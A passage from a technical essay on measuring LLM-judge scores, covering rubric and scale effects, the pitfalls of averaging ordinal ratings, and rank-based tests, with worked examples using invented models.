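This conversion assumes that equal differences on one scale match equal differences on the other. Suppose a judge gives a 60 to the sentences it would rate 4 out of 7, and a 90 to those it would rate 6. It ranks the sentences in the same order on both scales, and each rating on one scale always matches the same rating on the other. But the formula converts 60 to 4.6 and 90 to 6.4, so the judge appears to rate the sentences higher on the longer scale.

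The comparison between the finer scales and the seven-point ones depends most on this assumption. The −3 to 3 result depends on it less, because the conversion only adds 4, which matches the seven categories to those of the 1 to 7 scale in the same order. The formula therefore doesn't create the judges' tendency to choose higher categories on the −3 to 3 scale, although describing that tendency as 0.31 points still treats all the steps as equal. The comparison between people and judges on the 1 to 7 scale needs no conversion, and comparisons between prompts on the same scale apply the same conversion to both sets of ratings.

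The linear conversion between the judges' 0–100 scale and the seven-point scale people used also produced only small errors, so the two sets of ratings are probably related by something close to a straight line. This doesn't show that either scale has equal steps, because both could be uneven in the same places.

### The same five points with different numbers

A rank correlation avoids the conversion problem because it measures only how closely judges and people agree on the order of texts. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) uses it to test whether the choice of numerals matters. The judges rated the coherence of news summaries on a five-point scale numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7. All four versions have five levels, so a judge that treated the numbers only as labels would agree with people equally well on each.

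| Rank correlation with human ratings | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The familiar 1–5 range was best for Qwen but not for Llama. On the 2–6 range, Llama models gave mostly 4s and smaller Qwen models gave mostly 2s, which fits the preference for particular numerals described in the previous section. Fujinuma partly corrected for this by subtracting a smaller model's preferences from those of a larger model in the same family, which raised Qwen2.5-14B's average correlation over the four ranges from 0.39 to 0.44. Stronger models than these small, older ones may do better with unusual ranges.

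Replacing numbers with words can also change the ratings. Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, tested GPT-3.5 and four open models with 7 billion parameters. The models' ratings from 1 to 5 were more consistent with their ratings from 1 to 10 than with their answers on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", even though that scale also has five points.

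### Rubric order, score names and reference answers

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou et al., 2025) changed a standard five-level rubric one feature at a time. Five judges, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-4o, scored up to 5,421 responses from four benchmarks at temperature 0.

When the rubric listed the levels from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, GPT-4o changed its score on 20–24% of the responses, depending on the benchmark, and Qwen3-8B changed 32–46%. Replacing the numbers with the letters E to A changed 18–37% of the scores across the five judges, and Roman numerals changed 16–52%. Most changes were small. Reversing the order moved GPT-4o's scores by an average of 0.21 to 0.29 points, including responses whose scores stayed the same.

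These changes had little effect on agreement with human scores. On the largest benchmark, GPT-4o's rank correlation with those scores was 0.57 with the standard rubric and between 0.56 and 0.59 with the altered orders and names. Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats, such as descending rubrics or letter grades, because these sometimes improved the correlation. But the gains were small and varied between judges, so keeping one format throughout a comparison seems more important than finding the best one.

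Reference answers, which are sample answers that the judge can compare with the response, had a larger effect. A reference answer with a score attached is a scored example. With a reference scored 5, GPT-4o changed its score on 46% of the responses, but its agreement with people improved. When the reference was scored between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 judges tended to give the response a similar score. Li and colleagues became interested in the problem when they added one example of a 4 to a judge's prompt for a financial adviser chatbot and the scores of unrelated responses shifted. In their tests, a reference with full marks was the safest choice.

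The order of a rubric's levels can affect a judge's rating, much like position bias in a multiple-choice test. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six open judges the same five-level rubric in ten orders, with every score appearing in every position equally often. A judge without a position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On ratings of news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 28% of the time and Gemma-3-27B chose the last 31% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B chose each position close to 20% of the time.

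Position bias can change which response wins. When Xu and colleagues averaged scores over all ten orders instead of using only the usual one, the top-ranked of four responses changed on 15–41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, since an average of ten scores can separate responses that have the same whole-number score. Averaging over different orders also improved correlation with human scores for the more biased judges. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement from ten, whereas repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%.

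Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect on the bias, but adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. This is some of the clearest evidence that examples stabilize a scale. It also agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 improved at the top of the scale when it was shown clock drawings that had already been scored.

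Examples are less effective without an explanation of the labels. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to classify 200 movie reviews from very negative to very positive, with 25 labeled examples in the prompt. The label 1 meant very negative in one version of the prompt and very positive in the other. After the answers were converted to the same scale, the two versions produced different classifications for 8.5% (GPT-5.4) to 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick) of the reviews. In a further experiment with Qwen3-8B, removing the label descriptions but keeping the examples raised the share of changed classifications by 49 percentage points. The model apparently couldn't reliably infer from the examples alone that the scale was reversed.

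The order and position of the examples also matter. Changing their order altered 10–33% of the verdicts on movie reviews, and moving some or all of them after the review altered 13.5–61.5%. The 61.5% was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose accuracy fell by 26 percentage points when all the examples came after the review. Evaluators who add examples to stabilize a scale should therefore keep the order and position of those examples fixed.

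### How long should a scale be?

Studies that compare scales of different lengths reach different conclusions. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the highest agreement on the shortest scale. Six LLM judges and 12 graduate students rated 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They could use fractions on all three, so the study tests the range of the numbers, not the number of available values. It measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls when they differ in level, even if the order is the same.

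| Study | Scales | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | 0–5, 0–10, 0–100, with fractions | Same items; people rated them on every scale | Agreement with people of 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840 |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | 1–7, −3 to 3, 0–1, 0–100 | Same sentences; people used only a 1–7 scale; linear conversion | 0–1 and 0–100 slightly closer to people |
| Wang, Zhou and colleagues | 5, 3 or 2 classes | Different texts for each length; share of exact matches | Fewer classes more accurate and more stable |
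| Xu and colleagues | Rubrics with 2, 3, 5 or 9 levels | Position bias, not agreement with people | Least bias with 3 or 5 levels for five of six judges |

The 0–5 scale leads the 0–100 scale by only 0.013 in the first row, and the best scale varied by task. The 0–100 scale did best on sentence similarity, and the 0–10 scale did best on chatbot answers. The poor overall result for 0–10 may have more to do with the human raters than with the judges. Agreement among the six male raters fell from 0.90 on the 0–5 scale to 0.84 on the 0–10 scale, while agreement among the six female raters stayed at 0.93. The judges agreed with each other slightly better on the 0–10 scale than on the other two.

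Vaugrante and Hagendorff kept the human ratings on one fixed scale, which avoids that problem but makes the comparison depend on the linear conversion. Their longer scales also had more distinct values, so a judge could get closer to a fractional human average. This advantage disappears when fractions are available on every scale, as in Li, Zhao and colleagues.

The most dramatic-sounding result, from Wang, Zhou and colleagues, mixes the effect of scale length with differences in the texts and in chance accuracy. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher with three classes than with five, and 44 points higher with two. The five-class texts were movie and business reviews, the three-class texts were tweets rated for sentiment, and the two-class texts were posts that might contain hate speech or offensive language. Random guessing is also right 50% of the time with two classes and only 20% with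 five. The rank correlation with the correct labels, which isn't inflated by shorter scales in the same way, rose by less than 0.03.

None of these studies establishes a best length, partly because they measure different things. A shorter scale makes exact agreement easier but produces more ties, as Girrbach and colleagues found when they compared five points with ten. Evaluators lose little by using a short scale if they only need to know whether a response is acceptable, but they need finer distinctions to choose the best of several good responses. For most purposes, the differences between scales of 5, 7 or 100 points look smaller than the differences between judges.

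Li, Zhao and colleagues also checked whether each judge's scores agreed across the three ranges after a linear conversion. Average agreement was 0.96 for moral choices but only 0.74 for chatbot answers, where one small model, Mistral-7B, scored just 0.48. Converting an old result from a ten-point scale to a five-point one is therefore no substitute for running the judge again.

### Stable levels and equal steps

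Good anchors keep the cutpoints on the latent scale in the same place across runs and judges, so the same response gets the same score. They don't make the cutpoints evenly spaced. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their human raters a full set of labels and descriptions for toxicity, but even these establish only the order of the scores.

An evaluator can give a rubric equal steps by tying the scores to a count, such as by deducting one point for each factual error. The scores are then interval data about the number of errors but still ordinal data about quality, because the first error in a set of medical instructions may do far more harm than the fourth.

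The same limit applies to models A and B from the first section. A better rubric and well-chosen examples could lead every judge to give fives to exactly the same responses, but which model has the higher average would still depend on the size assigned to the step from 4 to 5.

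## What goes wrong when ordinal scores are averaged

In the running example, model B's average score is 0.03 higher than model A's, but A's average would be higher if the step from 4 to 5 were more than 1.15 times as large as each of the other steps. Rating more responses would give a more precise estimate of the share at each score, but it would not help determine the size of that step.

### When no relabeling can change the winner

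The difference between the two models' means is a sum over the four steps of the scale. Each term is the size of a step, which is always positive, multiplied by the difference between the models in the share of responses that score above that step. If one model has at least as large a share as the other at or above every score, which statisticians call stochastic dominance, no order-preserving relabeling can put its mean below the other's. If each model has the larger share at or above some score, the analyst can give either one the higher mean by making the right step large enough.

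A and B fail the condition because B has more responses at or above 2, 3 and 4, but A has twice as many fives. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the differences at the two ends of the scale (8 and 20 percentage points) are each more than seven standard errors. If 220 of B's fours had been fives, B would have had more responses at or above every score from 2 to 5, and so a higher mean under any labels.

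In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should check for dominance before comparing two groups by any single summary. The advice applies to medians and rank tests as well as means, since all three reduce a distribution to its general location. Their method compares four descriptions of the data: no difference, a constant shift, dominance, and a difference in which neither group dominates.

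Schnuerch and colleagues give the example of a survey from March 2020, in which more than 11,000 Americans rated how Donald Trump and their own state's officials were responding to the pandemic. Trump got more ratings of "excellent" (24% against 21%) but also far more of "poor" (32% against 8%). Schnuerch and colleagues found overwhelming evidence against dominance and concluded that it makes little sense to ask which response people rated better.

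That conclusion seems too strong. With 1 to 4 points for the four answers, the means are 2.41 for Trump and 2.83 for state officials. To reverse that order, the step from "good" to "excellent" would have to be worth about 15 times as much as each of the other steps, and few people would defend such a scale. For A and B, the last step would only have to be worth 1.15 times as much as each of the others, which plenty of people would defend. The step size at which the order reverses is therefore more informative than the fact that dominance fails.

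Splitting the survey by party resolved the conflict. Republicans rated Trump higher than state officials at every level, and Democrats did the opposite. An evaluator could similarly split the ratings of A and B, for example by prompt type. If A gets its fives on coding prompts and its ones on medical prompts, each kind of prompt may have a clear winner.

Dominance also extends to several measures at once. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) compares text-generation methods on both ordinal measures and measures whose differences are meaningful. One method beats another only if it does at least as well under every numerical scale compatible with the orderings and the meaningful differences.

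### False alarms, missed effects and reversals

The most influential case against averaging ordinal data comes from psychology. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) surveyed articles mentioning "Likert" in three leading journals. Every article that analyzed ordinal data (68, according to the lecture slides *Ordinal Models*) used a metric model. The paper then showed that these models can report effects that don't exist, miss effects that do, and get the direction of an effect wrong.

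Their argument relies on the latent scale. Suppose the quality of a model's responses follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a judge cuts this scale into scores at the cutpoints θ₁ to θ₄. The average score on a five-point scale is then 1 plus the shares of responses above each cutpoint:

average score = 1 + Φ((μ − θ₁)/σ) + Φ((μ − θ₂)/σ) + Φ((μ − θ₃)/σ) + Φ((μ − θ₄)/σ)

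where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z. The average score therefore depends on the spread of quality as well as its mean. The central figure in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* plots this relationship and marks pairs of groups that illustrate each error.

The following invented models show the same errors. All four face one judge with evenly spaced cutpoints at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5.

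| | Mean quality | Standard deviation of quality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 4.5 | 1 | 4.32 |
| Model D | 4.5 | 2 | 3.97 |
| Model E | 4.0 | 1 | 3.93 |
| Model F | 4.2 | 1 | 4.09 |

C and D illustrate a false alarm, since they have the same mean quality but their average scores differ by 0.35. With 100 responses from each model, a t-test would be significant about 65% of the time, and with 1,000 it would almost always be significant. D and E illustrate a missed effect, since their mean quality differs by 0.5 but their average scores are almost the same. D and F illustrate a reversal, since D has the higher mean quality but the lower average score.

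D's scores are too low because the scale stops at 5. D is erratic, and the judge can give only a 5 to responses with a quality of 6 or 7, so its best responses can't make up for its worst. If the models had a mean quality of 3, in the middle of the scale, the errors at the two ends would cancel out and C and D would have the same average score. Averages are therefore prone to this error when a judge's scores cluster near the top, as many judges' scores do.

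The same compression produces spurious interactions. Suppose a small model has a mean latent quality of 3 and a large one has a mean of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and an instruction to check facts raises each mean by exactly 1. The small model's average score rises by 0.93, from 3.00 to 3.93, while the large model's rises by only 0.69, from 3.93 to 4.62. An analyst comparing these gains would conclude that the instruction helps small models more, although it improves the latent quality of both equally. Liddell and Kruschke found missed and reversed interactions as well as spurious ones, and all three errors also occurred in regressions that look for trends.

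Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial on ordinal models, give the causes as unequal steps between scores, non-normal score distributions, and unequal variances on the latent scale. They consider unequal steps the most important, but unequal steps alone cannot reverse a comparison between two groups. If both groups have the same cutpoints and latent spread, the group with the higher latent mean has a larger share of its responses above every cutpoint, however unevenly the cutpoints are spaced. Its average is therefore higher whatever numbers are assigned to the categories, as long as they preserve the order. Apart from sampling error, a reversal with shared cutpoints requires the groups to differ in latent spread. Unequal steps can still distort the size of a difference or create an interaction.

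This matters for comparing language models because they may differ in consistency. A model that occasionally fails completely may have a wider spread of scores than one that is consistently mediocre.

### The movie ratings

Kruschke tested the argument on real data in a blog post, *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018). He fitted two models with the same overall structure to the star ratings of 30 movies. The first, an ordered probit model, gave each movie its own latent mean and spread but used the same cutpoints for all of them. The second treated the stars as numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

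The two models ranked the movies quite differently. For example, the ordered probit model put movie 10 well above movie 26, while the metric model put movie 10 lower. The probit model also reproduced the shape of each movie's ratings much more closely. Some movies had many ratings at both ends of the scale, which a single bell curve over the star values cannot describe.

*Ordinal Models* uses another pair from a set of movie ratings. A t-test found that movie 10's mean rating was 0.14 standard deviations higher than movie 5's, but the ordered probit analysis found that its latent mean was 0.20 lower. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so the two methods gave significant results in opposite directions. The presenter admits to cherry-picking the pair and says that nobody knows how often the methods disagree in practice.

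The better fit is good evidence that the probit model describes the ratings more accurately, but weaker evidence that movie 10 is better than movie 26. The model assumes that quality is normally distributed on the latent scale. Stretching that scale at one end could change the order of the means without changing the probability of any star rating, so we can't use the histograms to choose between the scales.

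The economists Bond and Lang made this objection in the study of happiness, where surveys ask people whether they are very, pretty or not too happy. Their article for the World Economic Forum (2014) compares two groups with equal numbers of "not too happy" people, of which group A has more "very happy" people. Group A therefore has the higher mean under any numerical labels that keep the answers in order. Yet an ordered probit model estimates that group B is happier on average, with a latent mean of −0.14 against −0.18 for group A. This is because the model estimates from the answers that happiness varies more in group A, which makes its unhappiest members unhappier than group B's, although the survey doesn't record how unhappy they are.

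Bond and Lang (2019) proved in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that, unless two groups have exactly equal variances, a different scaling of the latent quantity can reverse how an ordered probit model ranks them.

For example, quality has no natural unit, so we could replace each quality x for models D and F with −exp(−x/2), which keeps the order but stretches the bottom of the scale. The means become −0.17 for D and −0.14 for F, so F is now ahead. D has more excellent and more terrible responses than F, as A does compared with B, so choosing between them again depends on how much each kind counts. In Liddell and Kruschke's reversal, average scores and means on a normal latent scale really do disagree, but calling the latent-scale ordering the true one assumes that scale is the right one.

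### Why averaging several items doesn't help

Researchers often average several related ratings, hoping the result will behave like interval data. Liddell and Kruschke argue that averaging doesn't solve or reduce these problems.

Suppose, for C and D, that the judge rates ten aspects of each response and that every aspect has the means, spreads and cutpoints in the table. The expected average of the ten scores is still 4.32 for C and 3.97 for D, because averaging equally distorted scores doesn't reduce the distortion. The average has less random variation than a single score, however, so a t-test becomes more likely to report the false difference. The average can also take many more values than a single rating, and its distribution may look reassuringly like a bell curve.

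A set of easy and hard items may distinguish responses that would all get a 5 on a single item, because a response that gets the top score for being on topic can still lose points for the accuracy of its citations. A dozen near-identical questions about helpfulness would not have this advantage, and neither would repeated runs of the same judge, which reduce the noise in a rating without adding any range at the top.

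### How many real differences does a linear model miss?

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, studied a more ordinary problem with metric models. They asked how often an evaluation of generated text would detect a real difference between two systems (its statistical power).

They started with existing human ratings of summaries, dialogue, restaurant descriptions and other generated text. They fitted an ordered probit model to each dataset to get realistic cutpoints and realistic variation between raters and between texts. They then simulated experiments with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and 3 or 10 ratings per text. The true difference between the systems ranged from a quarter of the average distance between cutpoints to the whole distance. They ran 100 experiments for each combination and analyzed each one with both a linear mixed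 model and an ordered probit mixed model. Both models allow for differences between raters and between texts, but only the linear model treats the scores as interval data.

The ordinal model detected more of the real differences in every setting, and with 50 texts it was about as powerful as the linear model with 100. Its advantage was largest when the difference was small or the ratings varied a lot, and both conditions are common. Of the 12 differences between real systems that Howcroft and Rieser estimated, 9 were smaller than three quarters of the distance between cutpoints. With 100 texts and three ratings each, an evaluator would need the ordinal model to detect a difference of that size 80% of the time, unless the ratings were unusually consistent.

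Halving the number of texts is a substantial saving, but the design favors the ordinal model. An ordered probit model generated the data, so the ordinal analysis had the correct form. The main experiments also all contained a real difference, so they measured power but not the rate of false alarms. They therefore do not rule out that the ordinal analysis declares significance too readily, which would increase both.

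The result matters less for LLM judges than for human raters. Human ratings are expensive, so evaluations often use 50 or 100 texts, while a judge can rate thousands of responses cheaply. Larger samples make up for low power, but they don't correct the kind of error that separates C from D, and they make that error more likely to reach significance.

### The case for averaging

In a 2010 review, medical education researcher Geoff Norman defended the use of metric tests on Likert data. He drew on studies going back to the 1930s to conclude that t-tests, analysis of variance and correlation give the right answer even with small samples, non-normal data or ordinal ratings. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, a summary in a medical education journal, calls his evidence from real and simulated data compelling and agrees that metric tests are generally more robust than rank-based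 ones. It also cites more cautious experts, who ask for at least 5 to 10 observations per group and a roughly normal distribution.

This robustness arises because scores from 1 to 5 can't contain extreme outliers, so the average of a reasonably large sample is close to normally distributed even when the individual scores are not. If two models have the same distribution of scores, a t-test at the 5% level will therefore give a significant result about 5% of the time. This remains true if the five scores are relabeled 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, although more uneven labels may require a larger sample.

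Simulations can settle the part of the disagreement that is about error rates of this kind, but the results don't all favor the t-test. Schnuerch and colleagues cite a 1998 comparison by Nanna and Sawilowsky in which a rank test controlled false alarms better and had more power than the t-test on Likert data. Howcroft and Rieser's experiments are also relevant to this dispute.

Liddell and Kruschke's false alarm falls outside the case that robustness studies usually examine, in which two groups have identical distributions. D is more variable than C, and the judge really does give C higher scores on average. A t-test that detects this difference is statistically correct. The result is a false alarm only if the analyst interprets it as a difference in mean quality. Norman can therefore be right about the test while Liddell and Kruschke are right about the interpretation.

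*Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) similarly distinguishes concerns about measurement from the assumptions of a statistical test, which rarely mention the type of scale. It recommends examining whether those assumptions are plausible instead of choosing a test by Stevens's categories. That is sensible advice for avoiding errors in a test, but it doesn't establish how large a difference in quality 0.03 points represents. Simulations can't establish this either, because it depends on how much quality differs between one score and the next.

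Sometimes the analyst wants to know the average score itself. If a contract pays a developer one dollar per point, the average score is the average payment. If a developer uses a judge's score as the reward when training a model, the developer is training the model to raise the average score. In these cases the numerals are not arbitrary, because relabeling the scores would change the payment or the reward.

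An evaluator can also assign points to each score based on how much that outcome is worth to the user. A medical advice service might set the five scores at 0, 60, 80, 95 and 100, because avoiding harmful answers matters far more to it than polish. Model B then averages 87.6 and model A 81.0. A novelist who needs one excellent draft and can throw the rest away might choose 0, 1, 2, 10 and 100, which gives model A 42.5 and model B 25.1. Both sets of averages are meaningful, and they rank the models differently because the users want different things. Averaging the labels 1 to 5 also assigns a value to each outcome, though evaluators seldom defend that choice.

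### What the evidence from LLM judges shows

None of this evidence comes from LLM judges. Liddell and Kruschke surveyed psychology articles, the movie ratings come from people, and Howcroft and Rieser simulated human raters. Katoch and colleagues nevertheless cite Liddell and Kruschke as having shown that treating "ordinal judge scores" as interval data distorts estimated effects. Liddell and Kruschke's paper appeared five years before *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their mathematics applies to any rater with cutpoints, but it can't show how often the errors occur in LLM judges' scores.

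Katoch and colleagues' own analysis doesn't show this either. They reanalyzed judgments from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, and found that correcting for judge bias changed the order of about one pair of models in ten. But the corrections were for biases such as the judge's preference for longer answers and for models from its own developer. In their simulations, a statistical model that treats scores as ordinal recovered the true ranking better than simple averages did. But it also corrects for judge bias and uses pairwise comparisons, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of treating scores as ordinal.

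Direct comparisons of metric and ordinal models on LLM ratings are scarce, and the available ones mostly support using the simpler metric models. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) examines whether the stated source of a comment affects how logical it seems to people and to models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Refitting the ratings of logical accuracy and confidence with ordinal mixed models left its main conclusions unchanged.

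*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) had experts and four LLM evaluators rate simulated Japanese-language counseling sessions from 1 to 5 in half points. Ordinal models of these scores gave results in the same direction as the original findings. On all five outcomes, the differences between the AI counselors still depended on who was rating them, so this interaction was not just a product of treating the scores as interval data.

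*Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) describes a case in which a linear model should be fairly safe. Viewers rated captions from 1 to 7, and the paper argues that linear and ordinal models should give similar results because the distributions are not very skewed and neither the lowest nor the highest score reached 21% of the ratings in any condition. Many LLM judges give the top score far more often than that.

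Kim and colleagues provide further support for averages. They had GPT-5-mini score the responses of eight models on several numerical scales. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, one unusual range lowered the average by 9.8 points out of 100 compared with a five-point scale. The order of the eight models stayed the same on every scale, both there and on a set of mathematics problems. This suggests that the range chosen in the prompt has little effect on rankings. However, every ranking used average scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether an ordinal model would have ranked the eight models differently.

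Current practice is mixed. *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark of medical answers in two languages, applies linear mixed models to its judge's scores. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which describes software for determining when an evaluation has enough data, warns that averaging ordinal scores may assume too much and offers an ordinal model as an alternative.

There appears to be no published reanalysis of real LLM judge scores in which a metric model ranks two systems one way and an ordinal model significantly ranks them the other way. Such reversals may be rare, or few people may have looked for them. The ordinal refits in the counseling and logic studies were secondary checks on mostly large effects, which are the least likely to depend on the method. A better test would use pairs of models with similar averages and different spreads, like A and B, because the theory predicts trouble in those cases.

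## Rank tests and rank transforms

Model B's average score is slightly higher than model A's, but a standard rank test on the same 2,000 ratings shows a statistically significant difference in A's favor. Researchers often recommend rank tests for ordinal data because these tests use only the order of the scores.

### From scores to ranks

Ranking the ratings means sorting all 2,000 from lowest to highest and numbering the positions. Tied ratings each get the average of their positions. The two models have 120 ratings of 1 between them, in positions 1 to 120, so each of those ratings gets a rank of 60.5.

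| Score | Model A | Model B | Positions | Shared rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 1–120 | 60.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 121–300 | 210.5 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 | 301–750 | 525.5 |
| 4 | 200 | 450 | 751–1,400 | 1,075.5 |
| 5 | 400 | 200 | 1,401–2,000 | 1,700.5 |

Changing the labels to 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 keeps the ratings in the same order, so their ranks and any result that depends only on those ranks stay the same.

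A's ranks add up to 1,027,500, an average of 1,027.5 per response, and B's average is 973.5. The Mann–Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, checks whether a gap of this size would be likely if both sets of ratings came from the same distribution. Its statistic, U, is a model's rank sum minus the lowest sum it could have had:

U = 1,027,500 − (1,000 × 1,001) / 2 = 527,000

### The probability of superiority

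More simply, U is the number of points A gets when each of its responses is compared with each of B's, with one point for a higher score and half a point for a tie. A scores higher in 41.2% of the million pairs, B in 35.8%, and 23.0% are ties, so U = 412,000 + 115,000 = 527,000.

Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the probability of superiority, the chance that a random response from A scores above a random response from B, with ties counted as half. Here it is 0.527.

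If the two distributions were identical, U would average 500,000. Its standard deviation, with n responses from each model, N in total and t ratings tied at each score, is

√{ (n_A × n_B × (N + 1) / 12) × [1 − Σ(t³ − t) / (N³ − N)] }

The bracketed term is the tie correction, which lowers the standard deviation from 12,913 to 12,428. A's U is therefore 2.17 standard deviations above its expected value (p = 0.03). The difference in means is −0.03 with a standard error of 0.05, which is not significant (p = 0.56).

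These results are consistent because the tests measure different quantities. A comparison of means gives a 5 against a 1 four times the weight of a 5 against a 4, while the probability of superiority counts each as one win. More than half of the wins from A's fives are over B's fours, by a single point, and A's ones lose by up to four points, but each loss still counts only once.

Cliff's delta is the share of pairs that A wins minus the share it loses, here 0.412 − 0.358 = 0.054. It runs from −1 to 1 and equals twice the probability of superiority minus 1. For two separate groups, the rank-biserial correlation is the same number. This delta is small and reaches significance only because the samples are large, so the effect size is worth reporting alongside the p-value.

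### Ranks are also scores

In the table of ranks, the steps between neighboring scores are 150, 315, 550 and 625. Each step is half the number of ratings at the two scores combined. Putting these steps into the formula from the first section, with the signs reversed to give A's lead, produces

0.20 × 625 − 0.08 × 150 − 0.10 × 315 − 0.05 × 550 = 54

which is exactly the gap between the two average ranks. The rank test is therefore equivalent to comparing averages on a scale where the step from 4 to 5 is about four times as large as the step from 1 to 2. The reason for that ratio is that fours and fives are common in this data, which has nothing to do with how much better a 5 is than a 4.

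Thomas Lumley concludes in *Ordinal data* (2025) that rank tests are distribution-free but not ordinal, because they do arithmetic on ranks. Analysts who want conclusions that hold under any order-preserving relabeling of the categories must either justify a model that guarantees stochastic dominance or accept that most comparisons of two groups are undefined. By this standard, the comparison of A and B is undefined, even though the rank test picks a winner.

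Lumley's earlier essay, *Ordinal data, metadata, and models*, describes where rank tests are safe. The paper that introduced Frank Wilcoxon's rank test compared two fly sprays by the percentage of flies they killed. If one spray is simply stronger, its results are better across the whole range, and a rank test is safe. This often doesn't hold for a new version of a language model, which may improve on some prompts and get worse on others. A rank test then weighs the gains against the losses, giving more weight to common scores than to rare ones.

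### Groups with unequal spread

The Mann–Whitney test's standard error assumes that the two distributions are identical. If two models' ratings differ in spread, that standard error may be wrong even when the probability of superiority is exactly 0.5. The Brunner–Munzel test, published in 2000, tests only whether the probability of superiority is 0.5 and estimates the standard error without assuming equal spread.

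For each response from A, it calculates the share of B's responses that score lower, counting ties as half. A 5 from A gets 0.90 and a 1 gets 0.01. It does the same for B's responses against A's. If s_A² and s_B² are the variances of these shares, the standard error of the probability of superiority is

√(s_A² / n_A + s_B² / n_B) = √(0.123 / 1,000 + 0.041 / 1,000) = 0.0128

This gives a 95% interval of 0.502 to 0.552 and a p-value of about 0.035, close to the Mann–Whitney result. The two tests differ more when the groups are unequal in size. With 200 responses from A and 1,800 from B, and the same proportions of each rating, the standard error would be 0.020 for Mann–Whitney and 0.025 for Brunner–Munzel, so the Mann–Whitney test would find significance too often. With the group sizes swapped, the standard errors would be 0.021 and 0.017, and it would find significance too rarely. Since language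 models often differ in consistency, Brunner–Munzel is the better default.

Neither test removes the previous section's false alarm between models C and D, which have the same mean quality. C's probability of superiority over D is 0.5 on the latent scale but 0.547 on the judge's scores, so with 1,000 responses from each model, both tests would nearly always show a significant difference.

### Two models on the same prompts

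Evaluators usually give competing models the same prompts, so a paired test can compare their scores prompt by prompt. Suppose models G and H answer 100 prompts and tie on 62. G gets a 5 and H gets a 4 on 26 prompts, while G gets a 1 and H gets a 3 on the other 12.

The sign test counts only which model scored higher, so relabeling the ratings cannot change its result as long as their order stays the same. G wins 26 to 12. If each model were equally likely to win, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time (p = 0.034).

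The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the differences. It ranks the differences between paired scores by size and adds up the ranks for each model. The 26 one-point differences share a rank of 13.5 and the 12 two-point differences share a rank of 32.5, so G gets 351 and H gets 390. The difference is not significant (p = 0.77).

With the labels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, G's wins become differences of 25 and H's become differences of 6. G's wins now have the higher ranks, so the rank totals are 663 for G and 78 for H, and G is ahead with a p-value below 0.0001. The signed-rank test fails the relabeling test because it subtracts scores before ranking.

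Syiem and Velloso therefore class it among the tests that assume interval data, although researchers often choose it to avoid that assumption. It appeared 61 times in their sample of human-computer interaction papers. In total, 319 of the 527 tests they classified relied on interval data, a count that includes standard metric tests.

The signed-rank test was also the most common follow-up to the Friedman test, which uses only the order of the scores. The Friedman test ranks the models' scores within each prompt and compares the average ranks. With two models, it amounts to a sign test. Following it with signed-rank tests brings back the assumption that differences between scores can be compared by size, which the Friedman test doesn't require.

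Unequal spread can also cause too many false positives in the signed-rank test. In *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform*, Tsandilas and Casiez simulated paired conditions with the same center but different spreads. The signed-rank test found differences well over 5% of the time. The Friedman test stayed closest to 5%, but it was less likely to detect real differences than an analysis of variance on ranks.

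The sign test also has a drawback, which is that it gives H's advantage on the 12 prompts where G gets a 1 no more weight than G's advantage where both answers are good. A medical advice service might reasonably prefer H.

### Designs with several factors

An evaluation may vary two factors, such as the model and whether the prompt includes an instruction to check facts. Analysts want to know the effect of each factor and whether the two interact, as they would if the instruction helped some models more than others. The standard rank tests handle only one factor. In a simple extension called the rank transform, analysts replace every score with its rank in the whole dataset and run an ordinary analysis of variance on the ranks.

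This works reasonably well for a single factor but can create interactions. Suppose three models have mean quality of 2, 4 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the instruction raises every mean by 1. There is no interaction in quality. Ranking all the responses together gives these average positions, as percentages of the way up the list:

| | Without instruction | With instruction | Gain |
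|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 14.0 | 26.6 | 12.7 |
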